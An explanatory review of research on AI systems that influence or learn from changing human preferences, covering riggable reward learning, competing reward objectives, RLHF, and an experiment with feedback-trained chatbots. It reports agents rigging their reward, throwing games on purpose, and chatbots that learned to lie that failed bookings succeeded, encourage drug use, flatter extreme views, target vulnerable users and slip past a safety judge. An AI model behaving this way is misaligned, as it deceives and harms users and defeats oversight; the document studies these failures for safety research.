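### Agents that learn the reward function as they act

In the cases so far, the designer fixed the objective in advance. Some agents learn what to optimise while acting, often from the people their actions affect. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows how such an agent can gain by influencing what it learns.

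In their main example, a child is choosing between two careers, banking and medicine, and asks one parent which to pursue. If the parent says "banker", the child adopts the reward function $R_B$, which is easy to satisfy and gives a reward of 10. If the parent says "doctor", the child adopts $R_D$, which gives a reward of only 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it learns nothing by asking. It is choosing its own reward function when it chooses which parent to ask, and it gets more reward by asking the mother.

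Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this riggable. To define the term, they describe a learning process $\rho$ by the probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ that it assigns to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. The average reward function after that history is

$$e_\rho(h) = \sum_{R} P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$$

The process is unriggable if the agent's policy $\pi$ makes no difference to the expected value of this average. That is, the sum

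$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h)$$

must be the same for every $\pi$, where $\xi$ now stands for the agent's prior beliefs about its environment. The same must hold from any later point in the interaction. The child's process fails, since the sum is $R_B$ under the policy of asking the mother and $R_D$ under the policy of asking the father.

Riggable learning can make an agent act against every reward function it is considering. Suppose the child loses 1 point under both functions for asking the mother. The child still asks her, because that leaves 10 − 1 = 9 points, more than the 1 point available after asking the father. Yet asking the father would have scored higher under both functions, with 10 instead of 9 under $R_B$ and 1 instead of 0 under $R_D$.

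An agent may also avoid learning. Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid version of the example, where an agent that had asked neither parent gave each reward function a weight of one half. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither and walk straight to the money. This earned 4.9 under its equal weighting, but −0.1 under the doctor's reward function. An agent that treated the answer the mother would give as correct, whether or not it asked her, went to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

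An agent can manipulate even an unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess on a side chosen by a coin toss and is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The two possible reward functions, one for a White win and one for a Black win, are equally likely whether or not it does this, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by reversing the reward and then losing on purpose, since losing at chess is much easier than winning.

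A stronger condition excludes this. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's actions can reveal but not alter. Formally, there must be a fixed rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment $\mu$, such that

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

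The child's process meets this condition if the parents are certain to agree, because asking either one only reveals what both of them think. (Carroll and colleagues use "uninfluenceable" for a setting in which no policy can affect the user's reward function; here it describes how the agent learns.)

When an agent can change its user, the user does not automatically supply such a fact, so the designer has to choose one. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about a reward function written in an envelope. If the agent must maximise the function that was there an hour ago, it cannot influence its target. If it must maximise whatever function is there in an hour, it can write its own. If it must maximise the function that would have been there in an hour had nobody switched it on, it again cannot influence its target. For a user, the first instruction corresponds to the preferences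 they started with, and the third to the preferences they would have developed without the agent.

Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any learning process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable, so to get this safety the designer must settle a great deal in advance. To use the preferences someone would have developed without the agent, the designer must also know what "without the agent" means.

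### What counts as doing nothing

A recommender system always has to show something, so playing a listener's usual music is not really inaction. Carroll and colleagues face this problem in their example of a system that can show either news or clickbait. They treat showing news as inaction because a feed ranked by users' votes would probably show it by default, and they admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

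Researchers who study algorithmic amplification, the extra exposure a platform's algorithm gives to some content, have the same problem. Carroll and colleagues say the most common baseline is perhaps a feed in reverse chronological order. Other studies have compared a platform's algorithm with random recommendations, another recommender system, or no platform at all. These baselines measure different things. A chronological feed keeps the platform and the accounts a person follows, so the comparison isolates the effect of the ranking, but it isn't neutral because it favours whoever posts most often. If the baseline is no platform, everything the service does to its users counts as influence, including putting them in touch with their friends.

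The verdict on an objective can depend entirely on this choice. In the clickbait example, clickbait scores higher at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. If every step counts as the user would have scored it at the start, the optimal policy is to show clickbait throughout. If every step counts as the user would score it at the end, the optimal policy is to show news. Carroll and colleagues' baseline is news, but a company whose present feed is full of clickbait might take that feed as its starting point. The test then gives the opposite results:

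| Whose evaluations count | Optimal policy | Inaction means news | Inaction means clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's at the start | Clickbait | Influence incentive | No influence incentive |
| The user's at the end | News | No influence incentive | Influence incentive |

With clickbait as the baseline, a system that stops disillusioning its users is the one that influences them.

An assistant can stay silent, but if it is already in use, silence is itself a change. Someone who has talked to a chatbot every evening for a year may react strongly if it stops answering, or may switch to a competitor that influences them more. The result also depends on when the comparison starts. If it starts today, the user's initial cognitive state already includes the chatbot's effects from the past year, and leaving them in that state counts as no influence. If it starts before they first used the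 chatbot, the designer has to estimate how that year would have gone without it.

Testing against several baselines does not remove the need to choose one. If two baselines lead to different reward evolutions, no policy can match both, so an objective with a single optimal policy has an influence incentive relative to at least one of them. Carroll and colleagues still find the inaction policy useful for theoretical analysis, but they advise extra caution about influence where inaction is especially hard to define, as it is for almost every recommender system.

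## Objectives based on past, present, future or idealised preferences

*Moral Change or Noise?* sets out the options for a developer when a person's judgments shift, which are to aim for the latest judgments, earlier ones or some combination. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, four of which score each step by one version of the user and add up the scores. Real-time reward uses the user as they are at that step, final reward uses the user at the end of the interaction, initial reward uses the user at the start, and privileged reward uses a version that the designer has singled out as correct. If $r_t(\theta)$ is the score that the user in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to step $t$, the four utility functions $U(\xi)$ differ only in which $\theta$ they use.

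### Real-time reward

$$U_{\text{real-time}}(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_t)$$

The case for real-time reward is that the person living through a moment is the right judge of it. When Alice eats dinner in the tenth week of her new routine, she no longer has the preferences she had in the first week. The objective also does not reward an agent for making someone miserable in pursuit of a plan that person has since given up.

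The problem in Bob's example is that the highest-reward policy turns him into a conspiracy theorist at once and keeps him one. Over five steps, doing nothing earns a reward of 50, while showing him conspiracy theories throughout earns 300, because natural Bob objects only at the first step. Later rewards make up for that penalty in any interaction of three steps or more.

Carroll and colleagues find this objectionable. A defender of real-time reward can reply that the conclusion is right if the numbers are, because Bob has one bad step and four very good ones, and other people's distaste for conspiracy theories shouldn't override his own scores. This reply assumes that rewards at different times add up to a measure of how well the whole interaction went, and that a reward of 100 from one version of Bob means as much as 100 from another.

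Philosophers dispute the assumption that rewards add up. According to Carroll and colleagues, Griffin (1986) criticised the "totting-up" model of well-being, and Rosati (2013) described the view that the storyline of a life contributes to well-being in its own right. On that view, a life that goes from bad to good could be better than one with the same total in the opposite order. All eight objectives rely on sums of rewards, so this objection is not specific to real-time reward. A designer can also avoid the assumption by including the whole history in the situation and giving a single reward at the end.

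Comparability is the more serious problem. In another small example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent can influence the user or do nothing. Influence puts the user in a second cognitive state, or keeps them there, and doing nothing returns them to the original one. The two versions of the user score the actions like this:

| | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 5 | 0 |
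| Influenced version | 25 | 20 |

Both versions of the user prefer inaction by 5 points, so there is no normative ambiguity. Yet over five steps, constant inaction earns a real-time reward of only 25, while influencing the user four times and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 85. Real-time reward therefore favours influencing the user, even though both versions oppose it.

The influenced version's scores are the original scores plus 20. In an ordinary MDP with a fixed number of steps, adding 20 to every reward changes no decision, so one would normally say that the two versions want the same things. Under real-time reward, however, the added 20 determines the agent's decisions.

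Whether it should do so depends on what the 20 represents. The influenced state might be a cheerful mood in which the user enjoys everything more, and the influence might be a pep talk they find slightly annoying. In that case, real-time reward seems sensible and the user's opposition seems short-sighted. But the influenced user might just give higher scores without being any better off, so the agent would be annoying them for no benefit. The scores are the same in both cases. Carroll and colleagues concede that one could ask whether the system should move the user towards higher reward, but they would respect the user's autonomy. They argue that if the mood were worth the annoyance, the user's own scores for the influencing action should already reflect that. This reply is weaker than it looks, because users in their model can score actions but cannot directly score a change in their own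 state of mind.

The same thing can happen with groups. Parkes and Procaccia (2013) study collective decisions when people's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues interpret this work as allowing an optimal rule to start with actions that everyone dislikes, if those actions later bring the group into agreement.

Comparing scores across versions also encourages strategic scoring, as Carroll and colleagues warn. Over five steps, natural Bob could protect himself by scoring the first conspiracy theory below −350 instead of at −100. But if he chose −351, influenced Bob could cancel the effect by raising his own score from 100 to 101. Longer interactions require more exaggeration. Over fifty steps, natural Bob would have to score the theory below −4,400, though he dislikes conspiracy theories no more than before. A defender of such comparisons can insist on honest scores, but then needs a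 reward-learning method that can tell honest scores from strategic ones and put both versions' scores on one scale. Without such a method, the designer has no evidence from the data that the scores are comparable and is only assuming it.

### Final reward

$$U_{\text{final}}(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_H)$$

Final reward relies on hindsight, and people often understand what they want better after an experience than before it. For example, an adult may be glad of piano lessons that they hated as a child. Paul and Sunstein (2019) propose a similar standard for nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. Under their standard, a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Hindsight can also reveal some kinds of harm. In the clickbait example, the disillusioned user later regrets the clickbait, so an agent that maximises final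 reward shows news instead.

The problem is that the agent can choose which preferences are used to judge its actions. If the system shows Bob a conspiracy theory, he ends the step as influenced Bob, who scores that action at 100. If it does nothing, he ends as natural Bob, who scores inaction at 10. The objective therefore favours influence even at $H = 1$, where real-time reward would still choose inaction. Over five steps, influence scores 500 and inaction scores 50.

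Real-time reward at least penalised the system for the first step. Final reward removes that penalty because it judges the step by Bob's later preferences, when he no longer objects. Even if Bob initially scored conspiracy theories at minus a million, it would make no difference. He could prevent the influence only by inflating his score for inaction to more than 100, which brings back the problem of comparing different versions of a person. Carroll and colleagues call the objective a "carte blanche" for influence.

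A designer might try to fix final reward by letting the system's influence wear off before the user evaluates the steps. This works in Bob's example because one step of inaction returns him to his natural state. If the last of the five steps must be free of conspiracy theories, Bob always does the evaluation in that state. He assigns −390 to four steps of conspiracy theories followed by one of inaction, and 50 to five steps of inaction. But the fix works only if the influence fades when the system stops, and a person who has spent a year among conspiracy theorists may not go back to normal after a week without them.

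Another defence is to use final reward only where later judgments are better. But the developer must then know why the person changed, as with the shifting moral judgments in *Moral Change or Noise?*. The final reward formula does not include this information, so the judgment of someone who has learned from experience counts equally with that of someone the agent has worn down.

### Initial reward and lock-in

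$$U_{\text{initial}}(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_0)$$

The initial-reward objective doesn't depend on later changes in the user, so the agent may seem to have no reason to cause any. It also uses one scale throughout, which avoids having to compare rewards between different versions of the user. It handles Bob's case well if he starts in his natural state, because five steps of conspiracy theories score −500 and inaction scores 50, however Bob would rate them once influenced. It would also hold Alice's assistant to her original instruction. Carroll and colleagues relate this objective to the "present aim theory" that the philosopher Derek Parfit discusses in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The theory holds that people should act on their present aims without giving special weight to the aims they will have later.

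But the start of an interaction is an arbitrary moment. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses the system. The same formula then gives 500 to constant conspiracy theories and −500 to inaction. If some chance event returned him to his natural state halfway through, the best policy would be to turn him back into a conspiracy theorist, even though he would by then strongly object. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, where an agent keeps a person in a cognitive state they would otherwise have left. The term is adapted from "value lock-in", the worry that advanced AI could freeze the values of a whole society.

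Lock-in can also happen in less dramatic cases than conspiracy theories. A therapy chatbot's user may at first endorse unhealthy patterns of thought that they would later have come to question. A chatbot that serves their initial reward function encourages those patterns for as long as they keep talking to it. Measuring the user's preferences again every few months might not help, since a user who is locked in may simply ask for more of the same. *Constructive Alignment* warns that a snapshot of someone's preferences can misrepresent their longer-term commitments. A snapshot taken on the first day of therapy is especially likely to do so. Even a good snapshot goes out of date. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, systems strongly tied to users' historical preferences become increasingly misaligned as the world changes.

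Carroll and colleagues work through a more detailed case in the kitchen of Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together. They imagine a robot working beside a human who cares about the score and also about which job they do. The jobs are putting onions into pots and delivering finished soups, for which the human needs a plate. The human's reward function is

$$R_\theta = \Delta + \theta\, n + (1-\theta)\, p$$

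Here $\Delta$ is the change in the game score. The variable $n$ is 1 at a step where the human delivers an onion and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is defined the same way for plates. The taste parameter $\theta$ runs from 0, for someone who enjoys only plates, to 1, for someone who enjoys only onions. Doing a job makes the human like it more. Each onion delivered moves $\theta$ halfway to 1, and each plate moves it halfway to 0. A soup takes three onions and one plate and adds 25 to the score.

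Suppose the human starts at $\theta = 0$ and explores a far corner of the kitchen. On the way back, they could put an onion in a pot with little extra effort, which would help the score. That onion would move $\theta$ to ½. The three onions in a soup would then be worth 1.5 to the human and its plate only 0.5, so they would start to prefer handling onions over delivering plates. Under the original reward function, onions are worth nothing beyond their effect on the score, and each plate the human stops delivering loses a point. A robot that maximises initial reward therefore blocks the human's path to the pot.

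In the same kitchen, a robot that maximises real-time reward interferes in the opposite way. A human who loves onions can get up to 3 points of enjoyment from each soup, while one who loves plates can get only 1. So the robot stands in front of the plates until the human gives in and starts carrying onions. Maximising final reward has the same effect.

### Influence away from the starting preferences

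The robot protects the human's taste because that taste affects what the human will do next. Similarly, one agent in the grid world of rocks and diamonds avoided the user because a corrected reward function would have changed the agent's own later actions. The agent that ignored this effect had no reason to influence its reward function. Everitt and colleagues show that this holds only if the reward function is private, meaning it has no direct effect on the situation, and the rewards depend only on the situation.

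Those conditions are reasonable for code inside a machine, but a person's preferences are not private in this sense, because people act on them. An agent that serves a user's original preferences may therefore have an incentive to change the user, even in ways that move them away from those preferences.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Charlie, who drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and scores his situation at −1. Charlie always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the only way to get him to drink two is to make him aim for three, which the agent can do by making him anxious about dehydration. The original Charlie scores two units a day at 0, so an agent that maximises initial reward makes him anxious. The new Charlie, who is anxious and still drinks one unit less than he wants, scores the same two units at −5.

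They admit that the example is a little implausible, but it suggests that an agent can gain from changing a user's preferences even if it ignores the new ones. If Charlie's target had stayed at two units, he would have kept drinking one, and the agent would not have achieved its improvement. The causal test therefore finds an incentive here too. It found none when the music app served a listener's original taste, because the app chose the music and the listener's taste had no effect on what played.

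An AI assistant can also influence a user away from their starting preferences as a by-product. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, and his AI assistant could motivate him, but he would hate being a poet if he became one.

In their version, Derek the poet scores each step of his new life at −10. To complete the example with invented numbers, let ambitious Derek score a step as a poet at 10, and let both versions score a step of ordinary life at 0. Encouragement makes him a poet from the next step on. Without it, he goes back to ordinary life and the old ambition returns. Over five steps, starting from ordinary life, the totals are:

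| Assistant's policy | Initial reward | Real-time reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never encourage him | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encourage him throughout | 40 | −40 | −40 |
| Encourage him until the last step, then stop | 40 | −40 | 40 |

An assistant that optimises initial reward makes Derek a poet and has no reason to let him stop. However miserable he later became, the assistant's choice would stay the same, because the objective counts only his initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues point out that optimising initial reward can therefore be arbitrarily bad by real-time reward. They think this matters even to someone who distrusts real-time reward as a standard, since it seems wrong to keep a person constantly unhappy for the sake of a goal they no longer have.

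The best policy under final reward keeps Derek writing poetry for four miserable steps, then stops encouraging him early enough for his old ambition to return before the final evaluation. He then looks back on his years as a poet with satisfaction, even though he was miserable at the time. Letting the influence wear off before evaluating the outcome worked for Bob, but it produces this result for Derek. Real-time reward, which did so badly with the conspiracy theories, is the only one of the three objectives whose best policy leaves Derek alone.

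Some readers will side with ambitious Derek. He never claimed that poetry would make him happy, and people do give up comfort for work they believe in. If he had asked the assistant to keep him writing through the bad years, an assistant optimising initial reward would be doing what he asked. This is the best defence of the objective, and it also supports what Ulysses asked of his crew. It is much less convincing for Charlie, who wanted to drink more water but did not ask to be made anxious, or for the human in the kitchen, who did not ask to be protected from onions.

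A designer could modify the initial-reward objective by having the agent replan at each step using the user's current preferences. The agent then maximises reward over the next $H$ steps, as measured by the current $R_{\theta_t}$. This respects a change of mind once it has happened, but it can make the agent's behaviour incoherent. If it looks at least two steps ahead, Derek's assistant encourages him while he is ambitious, lets him quit when he is unhappy, and encourages him again when his ambition returns. This cycle repeats for as long as he uses it. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent with the same fault that spends several steps moving rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction to its reward function, has to clear them out to make room for diamonds. They add that such agents may put themselves in positions from which they cannot achieve a newly received objective. For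 example, Derek's assistant might have him resign from a job that he will soon want back.

Re-planning doesn't cure lock-in either. If Bob is influenced today, today's plan is to keep him influenced, and tomorrow's plan will be the same.

### Privileged reward

$$U_{\text{privileged}}(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta^*)$$

Privileged reward uses the reward function of a single cognitive state, $\theta^*$, at every step. The designer chooses $\theta^*$ because they judge it the right state from which to evaluate everything, regardless of when the user is in it. It can be a state that the user will pass through or one that no policy could produce.

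In many narrow cases, it seems easy to choose which preferences to privilege. Carroll and colleagues mention work by Evans and colleagues (2015) on people who give in to temptation, such as someone who eats a donut after saying they wouldn't want to. A method that treats the lapse as a bias recovers the preference behind the original resolution and privileges it. Kleinberg and colleagues (2022) model users of recommender systems as having impulsive and reflective preferences that can conflict. They measure welfare by the reflective preferences and show that optimising engagement often fails to serve them. Carroll and colleagues don't object to privileged reward if the chosen function leads to good behaviour, but they doubt that anyone can choose such a function outside simple settings.

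Their example of the AI personal trainer, which has the same numbers and transitions as Bob's, shows the difficulty. Diana is tired, scrolling through her phone on the couch, and does not want a nudge to exercise. But a nudge energises her, and once energised, she wants more nudges, even at times when she will be tired and not want them.

Many people would still side with natural Bob, who exists without the system, and with energised Diana, whom the system creates. Carroll and colleagues imagine an environment that begins at random as one example or the other. Any general rule that picks $\theta^*$ from the mathematical structure has to treat the two alike, so if those intuitions are correct, the rule is wrong about one of them. But the intuitions may be wrong. Someone could hold that tired Diana has a right to be left in peace and that the trainer is being paternalistic.

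One could object that the model leaves out whatever makes Bob's case different from Diana's, and that a fuller description would settle the matter. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on incomplete specification, but they think it would be very hard in practice to represent everything morally relevant, or to elicit it from people as rewards. A designer can pick $\theta^*$ by hand for a single example, but the designer of a social media feed needs one objective for all the ways the feed influences people.

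The most ambitious way to choose $\theta^*$ is to idealise preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed doing this through coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV (2004). *Positive Alignment* (2026) explains that people's current wishes may be confused, biased, ignorant, inconsistent and self-destructive, so a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions rather than simply act on those wishes. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's description of CEV as what we would wish for if, among other things, we knew more and "were more the people we wished we were". Yudkowsky had all of humanity in mind, but Carroll and colleagues note that the same thinking applies to an individual. Ideal-observer theories in philosophy, such as Firth's, have the same form, with an ideal judge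 in place of the improved self.

In DR-MDP notation, each of these theories specifies a $\theta^*$ that nobody will reach. The objective can still use $\theta^*$, because it needs only the corresponding reward function, but someone has to supply that function without being able to ask a person at $\theta^*$. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI systems should follow people's aspirations rather than their flaws, objects that CEV makes correctness depend on what humanity would want, so a developer has to solve the full extrapolation problem before the standard gives any guidance. The problem may also have no single answer, and *Positive Alignment* does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint.

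Even a developer who could compute the idealised preferences would need a reason to follow them. The quilt paper objects that CEV assumes the hypothetical state reflects human values more truly than the messy preferences people express. It acknowledges that careful versions of CEV treat the extrapolated wishes as highly uncertain and use that uncertainty to make an AI system more cautious, but argues that they still give those wishes precedence, whether as a real target or as an unreachable limit. Parfit (1982) had a related worry about judging a whole life from outside time. Carroll and colleagues report that he rejected such a judgement as a practical possibility because every evaluation comes from someone at a particular time.

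Idealising preferences still requires a choice of $\theta$, as the condition in Yudkowsky's formula that we be more the people we wished we were shows. In the first week, Alice wishes she were someone who enjoys salads. Ten weeks later, she may wish she were someone who doesn't fret about food. Each wish leads to a different ideal Alice, and the two may disagree about dinner as much as the real ones do. Choosing which wish to extrapolate therefore means choosing between the earlier and the later Alice, which idealising was supposed to avoid.

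*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates three problems that this search for a correct target conflates: the normative problem of deciding what the target should be, the epistemic problem of finding out what people want and what actions will lead to, and the dynamic problem that arises when the target changes. Perfect knowledge of Alice, at every time and under every idealisation, would solve the epistemic problem but not the normative one. The paper cites Baum and Slavkovik's (2025) argument that combining different people's preferences can merely relocate the normative choices. Idealising one person's preferences seems to do the same, since we then have to choose the conditions under which preferences count instead of choosing among the preferences themselves.

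A well-chosen $\theta^*$ also doesn't stop the agent from influencing people. If a designer privileges ambitious Derek's preferences, the assistant makes him an unhappy poet, just as it does under initial reward. If a designer privileges the preferences of the anxious Charlie who aims for three units of water, the agent persuades him to aim for four, because only then will he drink three. *Position* points out that even an agent following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity endorses some benevolent deception.

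*Position* therefore proposes requiring accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules as a minimum for any system, whatever its objective, because almost any set of goals needs these to succeed. It argues that people can check some of this against the world today, unlike the output of CEV. An honesty requirement would probably stop a system from feeding Bob conspiracy theories, whichever version of him it served. But it would not settle what to do about Derek, since an assistant could encourage him for years without telling him anything false.

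## Which objective existing training methods resemble, and what they produce

Developers usually choose one of these objectives without meaning to, when they choose a source of feedback and a training method. Those choices determine which version of the user scores each step. Suppose the makers of Bob's video feed could learn what he likes from a thumbs-up button under every video, a survey about the whole month on its last day, or a questionnaire when he signs up. In each case they would write the same formula for what the system should maximise, a sum of rewards $R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ with no $\theta$ in it. But the button records Bob's preferences at the time of each video, the survey records his preferences at the end of the month, and the questionnaire records his preferences at the start. Training on these would resemble maximising real-time, final and initial reward respectively.

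Carroll and colleagues infer the implicit objectives of existing methods from who gives the feedback, when they give it, whether it covers one action or a whole interaction, and how much of the system's behaviour counts as one step. The matches between methods and objectives are approximate, because most of these methods come from work that did not consider changing preferences.

| Training set-up | Who gives feedback, and when | One step | Closest objective |
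|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender trained on total engagement | The user, at each item | A recommendation | Real-time reward |
| Recommender trained on the next click | The user, at each item | A recommendation | Myopic reward |
| Reward model learned once, then optimised over long conversations | The user, before the conversations | A conversational turn | Initial reward |
| Chatbot trained on one rating per conversation | The user, at the end | A conversational turn | Final reward |
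| Standard RLHF | An annotator, after reading each response | A token | Final reward |
| Standard RLHF | An annotator, after reading each response | A conversational turn | Myopic reward |

### Recommenders and reward models

Bob's click on a video reflects his preferences at that moment. Some recommender systems use reinforcement learning to maximise total clicks over a long series of recommendations. Their developers usually train them on logs of past behaviour, or on simulated users fitted to such logs. In both cases the reward for each step comes from the user's state of mind at that step, so the total is real-time reward. The system can gain reward by influencing users even if nobody intends it to, because predicting total clicks well requires learning from the data how users' tastes respond to recommendations.

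According to Carroll and colleagues (2024), most recommenders at the time maximised only immediate engagement, which makes them closer to myopic reward, although repeated retraining on longer-term measures can undo this short-sightedness.

Training most closely resembles the initial reward objective when developers first learn a reward model and then optimise it over long interactions. For example, developers might interview a user about what they want, fit a personal reward model to the answers, and train a chatbot on simulated conversations that the reward model scores from beginning to end. The resemblance holds only if the interview doesn't change the user's preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of a task, also resembles initial reward, but only if giving the demonstrations doesn't change the demonstrator's preferences.

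### Two readings of RLHF

In standard RLHF for language models, an annotator reads complete responses and then chooses between them. Which objective this matches depends on what counts as a step. If each token the model writes (a word or part of a word) is a step, RLHF matches final reward, because every token can slightly shift the annotator's cognitive state and they choose based on their state at the end. If the whole response is one step, RLHF matches myopic reward, because training maximises the score of a single action and ignores the rest of the conversation.

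RLHF does not reward a model for preparing the user to like a later response, because the later response is not included in the score. But it does reward persuasion within a response. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may explain some flattery and deception in language models, since a model can get an annotator to prefer its response by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out inconvenient information.

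Even with a single step, it matters when the annotator's standards are taken. If Bob were the annotator, he would reject a conspiracy theory by the standards he had before reading it, but approve of it by the standards he had after it converted him. Carroll and colleagues allow either set of standards in their myopic reading of RLHF. The later standards seem closer to practice, because annotators read a response before rating it.

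They concede that the token reading stretches the idea of preference change. An annotator who finds a response convincing by its last line has probably not acquired new values. The reading also assumes that annotators return to roughly the same starting state before each new response, perhaps because they work from the same guidelines.

### What the matches assume

The general argument for these matches rests on three assumptions:

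1. The situation $s$ contains enough information to identify the cognitive state of the person giving feedback.
2. People in the same cognitive state and situation change in the same way.
3. Training covers the range of situations and cognitive states that the system will meet in use, and the learned reward is accurate across that range.

Under these assumptions, a system can behave as if it had an explicit model of $\theta$, even if its developers never gave it one. For example, a long viewing history may show whether Bob is in his natural or his influenced state. The assumption about identifying the rater is reasonable for a recommender with years of data on each user, but much less so for RLHF, where the text an annotator rates usually includes nothing about the annotator.

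If the assumptions fail, the learned reward function mixes the judgments of different people in different cognitive states. Carroll and colleagues compare a fixed mixture of this kind to privileged reward, but with a privileged state $\theta^*$ that nobody chose and that perhaps nobody could ever be in. They cite Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), who showed that under certain assumptions RLHF combines different users' preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

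The Borda count can make odd trade-offs when a developer pools Alice's judgments from different months. Suppose three-fifths of the data come from dieting Alice, who ranks salad first, a burger second and pizza third. The rest come from later Alice, who ranks the burger first, pizza second and salad third. A dish gets one point for each dish ranked below it, so for every five rankings, the burger wins with 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points, while salad gets 3 × 2 = 6 and pizza gets 2. Without pizza, salad would win by 3 points to 2. The winner therefore depends on whether the developer asks about pizza, which Alice never ranks first.

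Carroll and colleagues argue that even a reward model this muddled can give an agent a reason to influence people. Any fixed reward function can make it worthwhile to change people, as initial reward did for Derek and Charlie, and an accidental mixture is unlikely to strike the right balance between a person's preferences at different times. They therefore regard their matches between training methods and objectives as probably favourable interpretations of current practice. Their argument is about plausibility and is not a proof, but the burden is now on anyone who thinks that noise in the data will protect users.

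### Influencing the annotator or the user

The agent gains directly from influencing whoever supplies the reward. In ordinary RLHF, that is the annotator, who may never have the problem the conversation is about. If the model later flatters a user, the user's reaction doesn't affect its reward, because training is over and the reward never included the user's verdict. Under the causal test, influence on the user is then a side effect, though it can still happen whenever what persuades annotators also persuades users. When the reward comes from users' thumbs-up ratings, the agent gains directly from influencing the users it serves.

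*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), also points out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators on average. But a user reveals a great deal during a conversation, so the model can adapt its tricks to that person. Annotators who hold their own conversations with the model before rating it are less protected, because they also reveal things about themselves.

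Developers still have good reasons to want users' ratings. Williams and colleagues point out that the ratings are free, favour products people enjoy using, and let a model adapt to individual tastes.

### A controlled test with simulated users

Williams and colleagues were the first to show in a controlled experiment how language models can learn to exploit user feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the positive and negative ratings, let it talk to more simulated users, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from individual examples labeled good or bad and doesn't need the paired comparisons used in RLHF.

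They wrote four kinds of task, with about 128,000 different opening prompts in all:

- **Therapy.** A user discusses a problem such as a temptation to take drugs, and rates a single reply.
- **Booking.** A user asks for a flight or another reservation, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see.
- **Advice.** A user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time, decides, and continues the conversation.
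- **Politics.** A user asks a question that gives away their political opinion, and rates a single reply.

When all the simulated users gave feedback that a chatbot could exploit, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use, violence and theft in users who wanted encouragement. The booking chatbot told users that their failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. The advice chatbot left out the drawbacks of harmful actions, and many more users went on to take those actions. The politics chatbot came to strongly agree with even the most extreme views. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion.

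The tasks resemble different objectives. The therapy and politics tasks involve one reply and one rating, so they resemble myopic reward. In the advice task, simulated users who take the harmful action have a good experience, which can raise their ratings in the rest of the conversation. The chatbot's first reply can therefore increase later ratings by changing the user's situation and mood, much as converting Bob increases later reward under real-time reward. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic. Someone who tries smoking because a chatbot played down the risks doesn't necessarily come back pleased.

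A new version of the therapy task no longer assumes that every user is exploitable. Most users reward sound advice, and only a small minority reward harmful encouragement. The minority's background descriptions suggest that they are gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seem independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading at still smaller proportions. The chatbot also learned to target users through cues other than descriptions that called them gullible.

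An example with invented numbers shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose encouraging a drug habit raises the rating by 1 point with a vulnerable user and lowers it by 1 point with anyone else. A chatbot that encouraged everyone would lose an average of 0.96 points per conversation, while one that encouraged only the vulnerable 2% would gain an average of 0.02. Training can still find this tiny gain because nothing offsets it. The assumption that the situation identifies the rater's cognitive state therefore matters in practice. When it holds, the training method matches a simple objective, and the system has the information it needs to treat vulnerable people differently.

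### Why the harm was hard to remove or detect

Williams and colleagues tried to repair the training with standard safety measures, which helped in some tasks and failed or backfired in others. Adding conventional safety data did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another language model as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training was more effective, but no version they tried worked best in every task. In the booking task, this filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage users from booking at all, which was harder for the judge to recognise as harmful. Some chatbots also became harmful after training only on borderline conversations that the judge had passed.

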